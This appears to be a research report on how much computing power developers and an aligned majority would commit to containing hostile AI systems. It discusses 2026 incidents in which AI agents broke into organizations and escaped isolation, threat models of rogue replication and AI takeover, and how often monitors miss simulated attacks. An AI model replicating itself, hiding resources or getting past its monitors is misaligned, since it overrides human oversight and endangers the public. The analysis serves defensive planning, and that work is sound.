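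Granting authority in advance shortens the time needed to decide and to release funds. Emergency contracting rules helped the Pentagon order Stingers in under three weeks, but parts were still missing. Loidolt recommends agreeing beforehand which warning signs should trigger a surge and practising the surge with manufacturers. A plan also needs to connect the money to a requirement. Peck (2026), *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns*, reports that the American government's audit office warned in November 2026 that the Pentagon had no such overarching plan for munitions.

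An unmistakable attack settles arguments about whether a threat is serious. Pearl Harbor sped up the conversion of American industry to war production after two years of argument, and COVID-19 changed behaviour across the United States within about two months. But a defender cannot make such an attack come early, and a hostile AI system that wanted time to grow would have good reason to avoid one.

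### The case for waiting

Most warnings do not lead to a war, and mobilizing after every alarm would be expensive. A simple comparison shows when waiting is cheaper. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, and suppose that after a further t months the defender will know for certain. Acting now costs the break-even share d. Waiting costs nothing if the alarm is false and about d × 2^(t/D) if it is real, so its expected cost is p·d·2^(t/D). Waiting is cheaper when

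p < 2^(−t/D)

If the attacker would double every six months and certainty is six months away, waiting takes fewer resources on average when the probability that the threat is real is below 50%. That threshold falls to 12.5% if certainty is eighteen months away, and rises to 89% if an investigation could provide it in one month. Faster detection therefore reduces the resources wasted on false alarms as well as the delay.

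The comparison assumes that both commitments last equally long. It leaves out damage done while the defender waits and the chance that the defender will be unable to commit the larger share later, both of which favour acting sooner. Repeated false alarms could favour waiting if they made people less willing to respond to a real threat.

Early purchases can also go out of date. Harrison describes how German forces met superior Soviet tanks in 1941 but had better tanks than the existing Soviet models by 1943. A country that had spent its whole budget on the best tanks of 1941 would have regretted it two years later. The PAC-3 programme reduced this risk by scheduling redesigns in advance and choosing parts based partly on how soon they would become obsolete.

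AI systems change faster than tanks, so software that recognises this year's hostile systems might miss next year's. Trained investigators and agreements that let them into data centres would probably stay useful longer. A defender that expected a long wait could invest in those first and delay committing large numbers of chips until it knew what to search for.

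## Measuring what is now spent on containing AI systems

No AI developer publishes what it spends on containing hostile AI systems. Analysts have to estimate the current mobilization share from partial disclosures, most of which companies made after something went wrong. A few concern computing power or staff and can be converted into rough percentages.

### What developers disclose

The most useful figure is for monitoring, in which software checks what an AI system is doing and flags unsafe behaviour. According to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that its new safety monitoring added about 20% to the computing power it needed. Monitoring therefore takes about a sixth of the total, or 20 units in every 120.

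OpenAI's overall share depends on how much of its work it monitors. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 12% of the world's AI computing power. Applying the August figure to that stock gives these shares:

| Part of OpenAI's computing power under monitoring | Monitoring as a share of OpenAI's total | Monitoring as a share of the world's total |
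|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| Half | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| All | 16.7% | 1.9% |

Half is a reasonable middle case for August, because OpenAI was mainly tightening controls on research and training, which took about half of its computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Coverage has probably grown since August. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes monitoring of the company's most advanced models in most internal and external settings, including all internal deployments that use tools. But the 20% may not apply everywhere, since an agent that works for hours probably needs more checking than a short answer to a customer.

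OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, as Clawdbytes (2026) reports. In the middle case, monitoring would cost about $4 billion a year. Such monitoring helps OpenAI contain its own systems, but it would not find hostile systems running on someone else's chips.

Anthropic has been less specific. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that the company had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, including public information and advocacy, but he gave no number. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. At that rate, one percent of this spending is about $180 million a year.

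There is no comparable figure for Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Counting safety papers would not provide one, because companies choose which research to publish and some security work has to stay secret.

The definition of safety spending could also be very broad. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that the best reason to keep training smarter models quickly is to build defences against other AI systems, and said that such defence would be a primary focus of the company's deployment efforts. If a developer counted the training of its next model as defence, its reported share could rise enormously even if its work stayed the same. A narrow count should include only work that the developer would not have done for commercial reasons.

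Even if the leading developers spent a high share of their resources on containment, it would be a small share of all the resources spent on AI. Epoch AI points out that most AI computing power probably does not go to these companies. The other users pay for ordinary cybersecurity, but there is no figure for how much of it would help against hostile AI systems.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to a new team over the next four years. The team, called Superalignment, was to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it.

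Both men left in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power. Press reports that month, citing people who knew the team's work, claimed that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and had never given it close to 20%. OpenAI disbanded the team soon after Sutskever left, as OODA Loop recounts, and moved its work to other research groups. OpenAI has not published how much computing power the team used.

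The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it applied to a fixed amount of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold over 2024 and 2025. A fifth of what the company had at the end of 2023 would have been only 1.2% of what it had two years later. If "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, the percentage would be higher, but it would still have shrunk as the company grew. To hold the mobilization share steady, a pledge has to be defined as a percentage of current resources.

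Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic said it would still keep to its original commitments if it had a substantial lead over its rivals. In July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a report by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, which found that the largest developers had weakened key commitments. A month later, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some of their training. Pledges have therefore been a poor guide to behaviour, overstating companies' caution in some cases and understating it in others, so records of what companies did under pressure deserve more weight.

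### Public institutes and private investment

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI systems. Britain's AI Security Institute, probably the best funded, had about £66 million a year in 2025, or roughly $88 million. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024. Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years, or about $7 million a year. Together they total about $105 million a year, though the figures are from different years and current budgets could be higher.

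Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, mostly on data centres and chips. The three institutes' combined budgets equal 0.014% of that, and the British institute's annual budget equals about one hour of the four companies' planned spending, averaged over the year.

The comparison is a little unfair to the institutes. Capital spending buys equipment that lasts for years, and an organization that only tests AI systems needs far less of it than one that builds them and serves the public. Institutes may also use public supercomputers that their own budgets do not cover. On the other hand, no published budget separates containment from the institutes' other work, such as testing whether AI systems could help people make biological weapons. There is also no combined figure for all countries, and China has published no equivalent.

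OpenAI's monitoring, at the middle estimate of $4 billion, would cost about 40 times as much as the three institutes together. The companies whose systems might need containing probably do most of the spending on containment. Outsiders can't check most of it, and a company can reduce it without asking anyone.

### Responses to the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its systems were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and found that its systems had broken into three organizations. In September, one of OpenAI's agents reached a public chatbot during a training task that should have been isolated.

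These incidents show what share of their work developers gave up when they had clear evidence of a problem. Some shares are unknown because the companies did not publish the totals needed to calculate them.

| Response | Time to respond | Duration | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training after the July attack | traced 7 days after the attack ended; pause announced 29 days after that | two weeks; longer for the largest planned run | no figure |
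| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training | announced 32 days after it disclosed the break-ins | several weeks | no figure |
| Anthropic moves about 150 product engineers | same announcement | no end date given | at most about 3% of staff |
| OpenAI pauses tool-using work on its most capable models | within 5 days of the September incident | ended by about 30 November | no figure |

The announcement dates set an upper limit on the response times, because both companies may have acted before they told the public. Even so, OpenAI responded much faster in September than in July. It probably helped that the company caught the second incident in its own training run and had already paused once. The September pause also followed disclosures about several earlier incidents, so it was not purely a response to the last one.

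The 3% figure for Anthropic's engineers is an upper limit calculated from the company's revenue. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and $6.6 million per employee over the latest twelve months. Revenue over the twelve months must have exceeded $33 billion, so Anthropic had at least 5,000 employees on this measure. The 150 people who moved to security, reliability and privacy work were therefore no more than 3% of them. Keeping a service running reliably has little to do with containment, so the share moved to containment work was smaller still.

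OpenAI's August pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards, but only for models that OpenAI intended to release. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold. At most, the company would have stopped all research and training for two weeks. If this work still took half of its computing power, OpenAI would have given up 50% of its computing power during the pause and 1.9% over the year.

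The true figure was certainly lower, because the pause was partial. A company can also easily reassign idle chips to serve more customers while it waits, and it then gives up very little. The chips would count fully towards the mobilization share only if they stood idle or did security work. A pause is still evidence that a developer is willing to accept delay, and developers in a close race may value the lost time more than the chips.

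Developers were often slow to find out what had happened, or at least to disclose it. The longest delay before disclosure in KTVU's account was about four months. Google disclosed in September, only after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, that its Gemini system had broken into three companies in May. Google may have known about the break-ins before it disclosed them.

Two former OpenAI employees criticized the responses. Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that companies had yet to use the extra time for serious preventive controls. David Robinson, who left OpenAI's safety staff in the autumn, accused the company of fixing problems only after they emerged, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. The dates above are consistent with his account but don't prove it, since safety work that prevents an incident rarely makes the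 news.

### Developments since October

Anthropic's next delay was not prompted by an incident. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation and announced steps the company was taking on its own. It had postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next major model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.

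These transfers probably involve about another 3% of Anthropic's staff. If none of these people were among the engineers who moved in August, the company has shifted about 6% of its staff towards safety and security within four months. The share who already worked in those areas is unknown, so the total share cannot be calculated from these figures.

The delay is harder to value. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The same article reports an estimate by the research nonprofit METR that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, six weeks of progress in late 2026 equals about twelve weeks in late 2025. But UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown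 in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued, which reduces the loss.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical article in the newsletter Tech Trenches, objected that the company had released new products in September and November, and that nobody outside it could confirm when training would otherwise have begun. The article still accepted that Anthropic had postponed something, because the company's October share prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

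Investors showed no sign of punishing the company, whose shares closed almost 16% higher on the day of the announcement. The rise does not show that investors approved of the delay, because index funds had to buy the shares that day, according to Tech Trenches.

OpenAI said that pausing training weakened its competitive position. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports the company's complaint that it had paused without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Brockman proposed common standards so that a careful company would not fall behind. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) had already concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down alone either. Its six-week delay is a partial exception, but neither company has offered to pause for long while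 others continue. Their position fits the theory of public goods, because a company that pauses loses ground while its competitors share the added safety.

OpenAI's monitoring is the only containment measure with a published figure for computing power, and it has been running for months. Developers might accept a permanent overhead more readily than a pause of uncertain length, because they can include the overhead in their prices and it doesn't stop them from training the next model.

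### How much spending AI risk could justify

Developers may now be spending more or less than the danger warrants. Jones calculated how much people should be willing to pay to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. That risk includes deliberate misuse, so some of that money would go to things other than containment.

American government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over twenty years, that $100,000 is roughly 5% of GDP per head each year.

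This rough sum assumes that money can remove the whole risk. Jones's full model drops that assumption. People spend a share s of their income on reducing the risk each year for T years, after which the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. Its probability is

δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^(s·T)]

The baseline values are:

- The risk without any spending, δ₀, is 1%.
- The avoidable fraction, φ, is 0.5, so even unlimited spending would leave half of the risk.
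- The effectiveness of spending, ξ, is 0.5. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable risk.
- The period, T, is ten years.

In the model, the rest of an average American's life is worth about 180 years of consumption, or about 120 after allowing for discounting and the ten years that pass first. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk is the one at which the last dollar is worth as much to people in reduced risk as it would be in consumption. With the baseline values, that share is 15.8% a year. Spending that much for ten years would remove two thirds of the avoidable risk and reduce the total risk from 1% to about 0.67%.

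Halving either the risk or the value of life lowers the best share to 8.3%. Giving weight to a future population as large as the present one raises it to 29.5%. Jones's baseline risk of 1% is cautious compared with the survey of AI researchers he cites, in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

Because these inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The best share was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of them, zero in 33.1%, and between the two in fewer than 2%, so the best choice in the model is nearly always to spend a great deal or nothing. The published version, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), says that spending at least 1% "can be justified" in most of the scenarios considered, a slightly softer claim than the draft's "optimal".

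One percent of US GDP is about $300 billion a year, more than 70 times the middle estimate of OpenAI's spending on monitoring.

### Testing the effectiveness assumption

Jones has no measurement behind the baseline value of ξ, and the result depends heavily on it. Solving his equation again for other values, with everything else at the baseline, gives:

| Avoidable risk that a year's GDP would remove (ξ) | Best share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
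|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 1.00% |
| 20% | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| 30% | 13.6% | 0.81% |
| 50% | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| 90% | 10.5% | 0.54% |

The best share of GDP to spend is zero until effectiveness (ξ) reaches about 15%, then rises to 1% by 15.6%. It falls again at very high effectiveness, because less spending is needed to get most of the benefit.

The threshold is lower when the risk is larger. If the risk is 5%, spending is worthwhile if spending a year's GDP would remove at least 3% of the avoidable part. If the risk is 0.1%, a year's GDP would have to remove about 81% of it. People who agree on how effective the spending would be can therefore disagree about whether it is worthwhile, because they estimate the risk differently.

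The simulations depend on the same assumption, since they treat every value of ξ from 0 to 0.99 as equally likely. A pessimist might allow only values between 0 and 0.2. A rough recalculation with that range gives zero as the best share in about three quarters of cases, which reverses the main result.

However, the pessimist's zero depends on the shape of the curve. The model uses a single number, ξ, to set the effect of both the first dollar and a whole year's GDP. When ξ is low, the first $10 billion achieves hardly more than the hundredth $10 billion. In practice, defenders can start with the most promising projects. At the baseline risk, removing all of the avoidable risk is worth about 60% of a year's GDP to Americans, or $18 trillion. A $10 billion programme would pay for itself by removing less than a tenth of 1% of that risk. A modest programme could therefore be well worth funding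 even if spending 1% of GDP were wasteful.

The curve could instead overstate the benefits. Small programmes might achieve almost nothing against hostile systems that copy themselves. Competition could also cancel some of the benefit, for example if one developer's delay let a less careful rival take the lead.

The events of 2026 provide some evidence, but not a value for ξ. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to Mathur, which suggests that much useful work could still be done at low cost. OpenAI expanded its monitoring in August, but an agent still got past its restrictions in September. OpenAI noticed and stopped the training run, so the new spending may have limited the damage without preventing the incident. Nobody has shown how much either effort changed the probability of a catastrophe.

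Spending more also requires enough people to do the work. If each specialist cost $1 million a year, including computing power, $300 billion would pay for 300,000 of them, about 60 times Anthropic's entire staff. So far, developers have added safety staff by moving people from other teams, which is quick but limits how many they can add. A sudden budget of $300 billion could achieve as little as the shell plant in Mesquite.

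Spending on monitoring can grow faster, because monitoring mostly needs chips. The four technology companies planned to spend $725 billion in 2026. If all of it went on computing power and a sixth of that went to monitoring, as OpenAI's 20% overhead implies, monitoring would cost about $120 billion, or 0.1% of world GDP.

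## Estimating the share an aligned majority would turn to containment

AI developers' safety spending mostly goes on keeping their own systems under control. Containing a hostile group with its own computing power would take a larger effort from many more owners. We estimate that effort by choosing a historical comparison that matches the attacker's size and how much the defenders think is at stake. We then deduct for free-riding, unusable resources and delay, and compare the result with the break-even share.

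In all three cases below, the attacker holds 1% of the world's AI computing power, about 150,000 H100-equivalents, when the first recognisable evidence of it appears. It commits all of this to the attack.

### How an attacker could reach 1%

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR examined one route, in which AI agents outside human control earn money, rent or buy chips, and run more copies of themselves. METR found no decisive barrier to their reaching the equivalent of thousands or millions of human workers. If they took 5% of the proceeds of one kind of email fraud, in which criminals impersonate a company's staff or suppliers, they would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year. METR also thought that competent agents could hide most of their chips by scattering them.

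The weak point in this account is the price of chips. If we assume a round $2 an hour to rent one H100-equivalent, 150,000 of them cost $2.6 billion a year, several times what the fraud would bring in. Renting chips is also riskier for the agents than fraud, because suppliers can check who their customers are and a growing population of agents has to keep renting more. METR expected shell companies to get past basic checks, but the agents would need this to work on a very large scale. Rogue replication therefore explains a small attacker better than one with 1% of the world's computing power. An attacker that large would probably have to run partly on the defenders' own machines.

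Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes a faster route. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky estimates that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. This figure is only illustrative because it depends on older cost estimates for a system arriving around 2036. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, recruit human allies to hold property for them, and take over a company's servers while appearing to do its work.

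Karnofsky assumes that AI systems coordinate against people, including most of the systems that people would turn to for help, so he doubts that a balance of power between companies and governments would protect anyone. But if most systems are aligned, easy copying helps the defenders as well, and with equally efficient software they can run 99 copies for every hostile one. His argument still matters for the estimate, because if the majority only appeared aligned, the attacker would have much more than 1% of all computing power. If the attacker held half, the defenders would have to commit everything they had to break even at a cost ratio of 1.

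### What the strategy-stealing assumption implies

Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, that a majority can copy whatever a minority does, doesn't specify how much of its resources the majority would commit to doing so. Suppose each side gains influence over the future in proportion to what it invests in gaining it, and an attacker with 1% of the resources invests all of them. A majority that invests 10% of its resources ends up with 91% of the influence, and it keeps its original 99% only by investing everything.

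The side with more to lose cannot copy some strategies. A hostile AI system does not need food or clean air, so it could threaten to release a pathogen, and people could not make the same threat. Defenders can't copy a surprise attack either. The assumption therefore suits a slow competition for wealth better than a violent or hidden one. In the estimate, the attacker's advantages raise the cost ratio.

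### How readily computing power can be reassigned

New weapons were slow to arrive in 1940 and 2022 largely because building or converting factories took time. A chip that answers customers' questions can switch to searching for hostile systems the same day. Stopping work can be even faster. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes OpenAI's new procedure, in which staff must pause a suspicious agent's activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

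Only a few companies would need to agree. The five largest owners hold 71% of the computing power that Epoch AI can track. If each reassigned a tenth of its chips, they would supply about a million H100-equivalents, seven times what the attacker has. The rent they would give up is modest for companies of this size. At $2 an hour per H100-equivalent, a tenth of the world's chips would rent for about $2.2 billion a month, while Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned capital spending of about $60 billion a month in 2026.

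However, rent understates the loss, because banks and hospitals run on the same clouds. A company that cut them off would break its contracts and might lose those customers permanently. Harrison shows that Britain met a similar limit in the First World War. Its colonies had about as much income as Britain, but they were far from the fighting and hard to tax, and most of their income went on subsistence. In 1914 the Allies and their colonies had 2.9 times the output of the other side, but the ratio was 1.8 among the great powers alone.

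Lack of trust could tie up more computing power than contracts do. Defenders would want to use their own AI systems to search for hostile ones, but might not know which of their systems were safe to use. According to Axios, Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only 8 in all ten. The attacks were deliberately difficult, but a company with such a monitor could not be confident that a data centre was free of hostile systems, and might have to switch off suspect machines.

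That would take many clean chips out of use even with a much better test. Suppose hostile systems run on 1% of all chips, and the test flags 80% of those chips and 5% of clean ones. It would flag 5.75% of all chips, and about six in seven of those would be clean. Defenders who switched off every flagged chip would switch off about seven chips for each hostile one. If hostile systems ran on only 0.1% of chips, that number would rise to 63, because nearly all the alarms would be false. Defenders can therefore lose the use of many more chips per hostile one when the attacker is small than when it is large. Owners can restart the clean chips after inspecting them, so the total loss depends mainly on how long inspection takes.

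Better tools could reduce some of these costs. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a switch that blocks an agent's credentials, but it works only for agents the customer already manages. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that run only with a valid licence, which would let someone cut off an attacker without relying on software the attacker might control. Axios notes that existing versions would need hardening and that countries with advanced chips would have to coordinate. Chips already in use would probably remain outside the scheme for years.

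We conclude that computing power departs from the historical pattern only in that it can remove most of the production delay, the last of the five parts of the mobilization lag. Owners of computing power still have to accept that the threat is real and decide what to give up, and owning chips doesn't make them more willing to do so than taxpayers were.

### How prepared governments are

A government could order owners to reassign or switch off their chips, but RAND, an American research organization, found reasons to doubt that the United States is ready to do so. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four exercises with 50 places, about a third filled by current or former officials. Participants played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody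 knew who was behind it. One week later in the game, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading around the world.

Participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They wanted to prepare for conflict in places such as the Taiwan Strait if China had launched the attack, but wanted China's help to lock down networks if a rogue AI system had. They saw the two responses as incompatible, so doubt about the culprit could delay a decision even among people who agreed that the danger was grave. Some measures made sense in either case, including isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. But participants thought the government had little ability to shut down selected systems, and they did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first.

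*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, identifies a gap before that stage: there is no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. It also warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. Michael Vermeer, a senior scientist at RAND, told Vox that people put forward "wild options" for stopping a rogue AI without thinking them through. One such option would be to shut down large parts of the internet.

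The exercises are weaker evidence about how much defenders would commit. Participants talked for two hours without giving up any real resources. In the scenario, AI agents spread worldwide before anyone identified them, whereas an attacker with 1% of all chips might be much easier to contain. The exercises also focused on government, although private companies own most of the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026 without waiting for a national plan. We therefore use RAND's findings to estimate the delay and history to estimate the size of the commitment.

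### Ten firms acting separately

The contest model shows how much effort free-riding could remove. Suppose ten equal firms hold 9.9 units of resources each and the attacker holds 1. Everything is at stake and the cost ratio is 1. If the defenders win, each firm keeps whatever it has not spent on defence, and if they lose, it keeps nothing. With total defensive effort F, the chance of winning is F/(F + 1), so a firm that spends Fᵢ can expect to keep

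(9.9 − Fᵢ) · F/(F + 1)

Each firm chooses its own spending and takes the others' as given. When all ten spend the same amount, their total spending F satisfies F² + 1.1F = 9.9, which gives F = 2.64, or about 2.7% of their combined resources. A single owner of all 99 units would commit 9.1%. Acting separately raises the chance of defeat from 10% to 27%.

The simpler calculation given with the contest model put the ten owners' effort at 2.2 units. In that calculation, each owner bore the cost of its effort whether the defenders won or lost. In this one, a defeated firm would have lost the money it spent on defence anyway, so defence costs each firm a little less on average and each spends a little more.

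Five equal firms would commit 3.9%, and a hundred would commit 0.6%. Ownership of AI chips is concentrated enough to put the real figure closer to the result for five or ten firms, unless the smaller owners also have to act. We treat the ten-firm result, which is about 30% of what a single decision-maker would commit, as a pessimistic case because people free-ride less in experiments than theory predicts and governments can compel owners to contribute.

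### Three cases

The table gives our own judgements, each as a middle estimate followed by a range. All shares are percentages of the defenders' computing power. We calculated the ranges for the usable share by multiplying the lowest values together and the highest values together, so results near either end are unlikely.

| | Disputed threat | Acknowledged but limited | Danger to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
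| Stake as the defenders see it | a few percent | about a tenth | everything |
| Share before deductions | 0.7% (0.3–1%) | 2.5% (1.5–4%) | 20% (10–40%) |
| Part left after free-riding | all | 50% (30–80%) | 70% (50–90%) |
| Part that is usable | 50% (30–70%) | 50% (30–70%) | 50% (30–70%) |
| Usable share | 0.35% (0.1–0.7%) | 0.6% (0.1–2.2%) | 7% (1.5–25%) |
| Arrival after first evidence | 12 months (6–24) | 6 months (3–9) | 2 months (1–4) |

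If the first evidence appeared on 1 January 2027, usable defence would be in place, under the middle estimates, at the start of January 2028 for a disputed threat, July 2027 for a limited one and March 2027 for a danger to everyone.

**Disputed threat.** Experts disagree about whether scattered incidents have a common cause. This is about level 2 on the five-level warning scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, where deployed systems show sporadic troubling behaviour. Owners would mostly redirect existing security budgets. The closest comparison is the recent shift of cybersecurity budgets towards software, which happened mainly because of AI and amounted to about 0.7% of IT spending. Companies made that shift separately, so the figure already reflects free-riding and needs no further deduction.

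New laws would probably not add much in time. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) polled 24 American experts in early 2025 on 11 kinds of legal and policy measures and found limited optimism. Individual politicians can react sooner than legislatures. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, appeared within weeks of the July attack on Hugging Face, but publishing an article does not commit any chips to containment. We set the longest delay at two years because an attacker that doubled every six months would by then hold 16% of all computing power, and few people would still dispute its existence.

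In the **acknowledged but limited** case, most owners accept that the hostile systems exist but expect them to do limited damage, as most Americans probably did with distant insurgencies. The American response to the attacks of September 2001 cost about 1.5% of GDP, and the Vietnam War cost 2.3% in its most expensive year. The contest model gives 2.2% when a tenth of everything is at stake. These comparisons all assume a single decision-maker, so free-riding reduces the share much more here than in the disputed case. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic took about a month after the July disclosures to announce their first pauses. Many owners would take longer to reach an agreement that included access to one another's data centres.

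**Danger to everyone.** After an unmistakable attack, nearly everyone believes the hostile systems could take everything. Americans gave up about 10% of their output in the worst quarter of COVID-19, and the United States devoted just over 40% of its income to the Second World War at its peak. In the contest model, a single defender commits 9.1% to 21.8%, depending on the cost ratio. Our estimate is below Britain's 55% because chip owners have no common government and could not rely on outside help. Free-riding reduces the share less than in a limited conflict, since governments would be much readier to compel owners to contribute. COVID-19 changed behaviour in about two months, and OpenAI's pause in September 2026 came within five days, so a delay of one to four months seems reasonable.

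In this case, defenders might agree to commit the most when it is too late to help much, because Level 5 on the institute's scale describes harm at scale with few options for containment left. Gruetzemacher (2026) uses a definition of loss of control that covers situations where regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The estimate applies only while regaining control is still possible.

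In all three cases, we count only half of the committed computing power as usable. The other half is chips left idle because nobody can vouch for the systems on them, and monitoring that protects the owner's own products but doesn't reach the attacker. We have no measurement to support this fraction. We don't deduct for the difficulty of finding hostile systems here because the cost ratio already accounts for it.

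### Comparison with the break-even share

The attacker keeps growing while the defenders prepare. We assume its fraction of all computing power doubles every six months and use the middle estimate for each arrival.

| | Disputed threat | Acknowledged but limited | Danger to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's fraction at arrival | 4.0% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| Break-even share, cost ratio 1 | 4.2% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
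| Break-even share, cost ratio 3 | 12.5% | 6.1% | 3.8% |
| Break-even share, cost ratio 10 | 42% | 20% | 13% |
| Usable share | 0.35% | 0.6% | 7% |
| Highest cost ratio at which it breaks even | 0.1 | 0.3 | 5.5 |

A majority that still disputes the threat falls far short. Even with the largest usable share in its range and the earliest arrival, it breaks even only if one unit of defence offsets about three units of attack. A majority that sees a limited threat also falls short on the middle estimate, though it breaks even at a cost ratio of about 1.6 with the most favourable combination of share and arrival time. When everyone accepts the danger, the middle estimate is enough at a cost ratio of 3 but not at 10, and the full range of break-even ratios runs from about 1 to about 22.

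The defenders could start in one case and move to another as the attacker grows. Suppose they dispute the threat for a year, then an unmistakable attack persuades everyone, and they need another two months to act. By then the attacker holds 5% of all computing power. Without the dispute, the same usable share of 7% would have broken even at a cost ratio of 5.5, but now it breaks even only at 1.3.

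They also have to survive long enough to mobilize. Harrison notes that the aggressors in both world wars planned short campaigns that would end before the other side's greater wealth could make a difference. This sometimes worked, as when France fell in 1940, although Britain and its allies eventually won the war. Hostile AI systems could make the same gamble, and a majority that lost its power supply or communications in the first week would get no benefit from chips it had planned to reassign in the second month.

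### Which input matters most

How serious the defenders believe the threat to be has the largest effect. The highest break-even cost ratio is less than 0.1 when the threat is disputed and 5.5 when everyone accepts it, a factor of about 65. The usable share grows twentyfold, and earlier arrival multiplies the ratio by a further factor of more than three. The attacker is the same size in both cases when the first evidence appears.

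The inputs within a case matter much less. The next table starts from the middle estimates for a danger to everyone and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Highest break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Share before deductions | 10% to 40% | 2.7 to 11 |
| Part that is usable | 30% to 70% | 3.3 to 7.7 |
| Part left after free-riding | 50% to 90% | 3.9 to 7.1 |
| Arrival | 4 months to 1 month | 4.3 to 6.2 |
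| Attacker's doubling time | 3 months to 12 months | 4.3 to 6.2 |

The true cost ratio is the second most important unknown. Raising it from 1 to 10 raises the share the defenders need from 1.3% to 13%, while no input in the table changes the result by more than a factor of about four. A better test for hostile systems would lower the ratio, because with fewer false alarms owners would switch off fewer clean machines for every hostile one they remove.

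The attacker's doubling time has little effect when the defenders respond in two months, but a great deal when they spend a year arguing.
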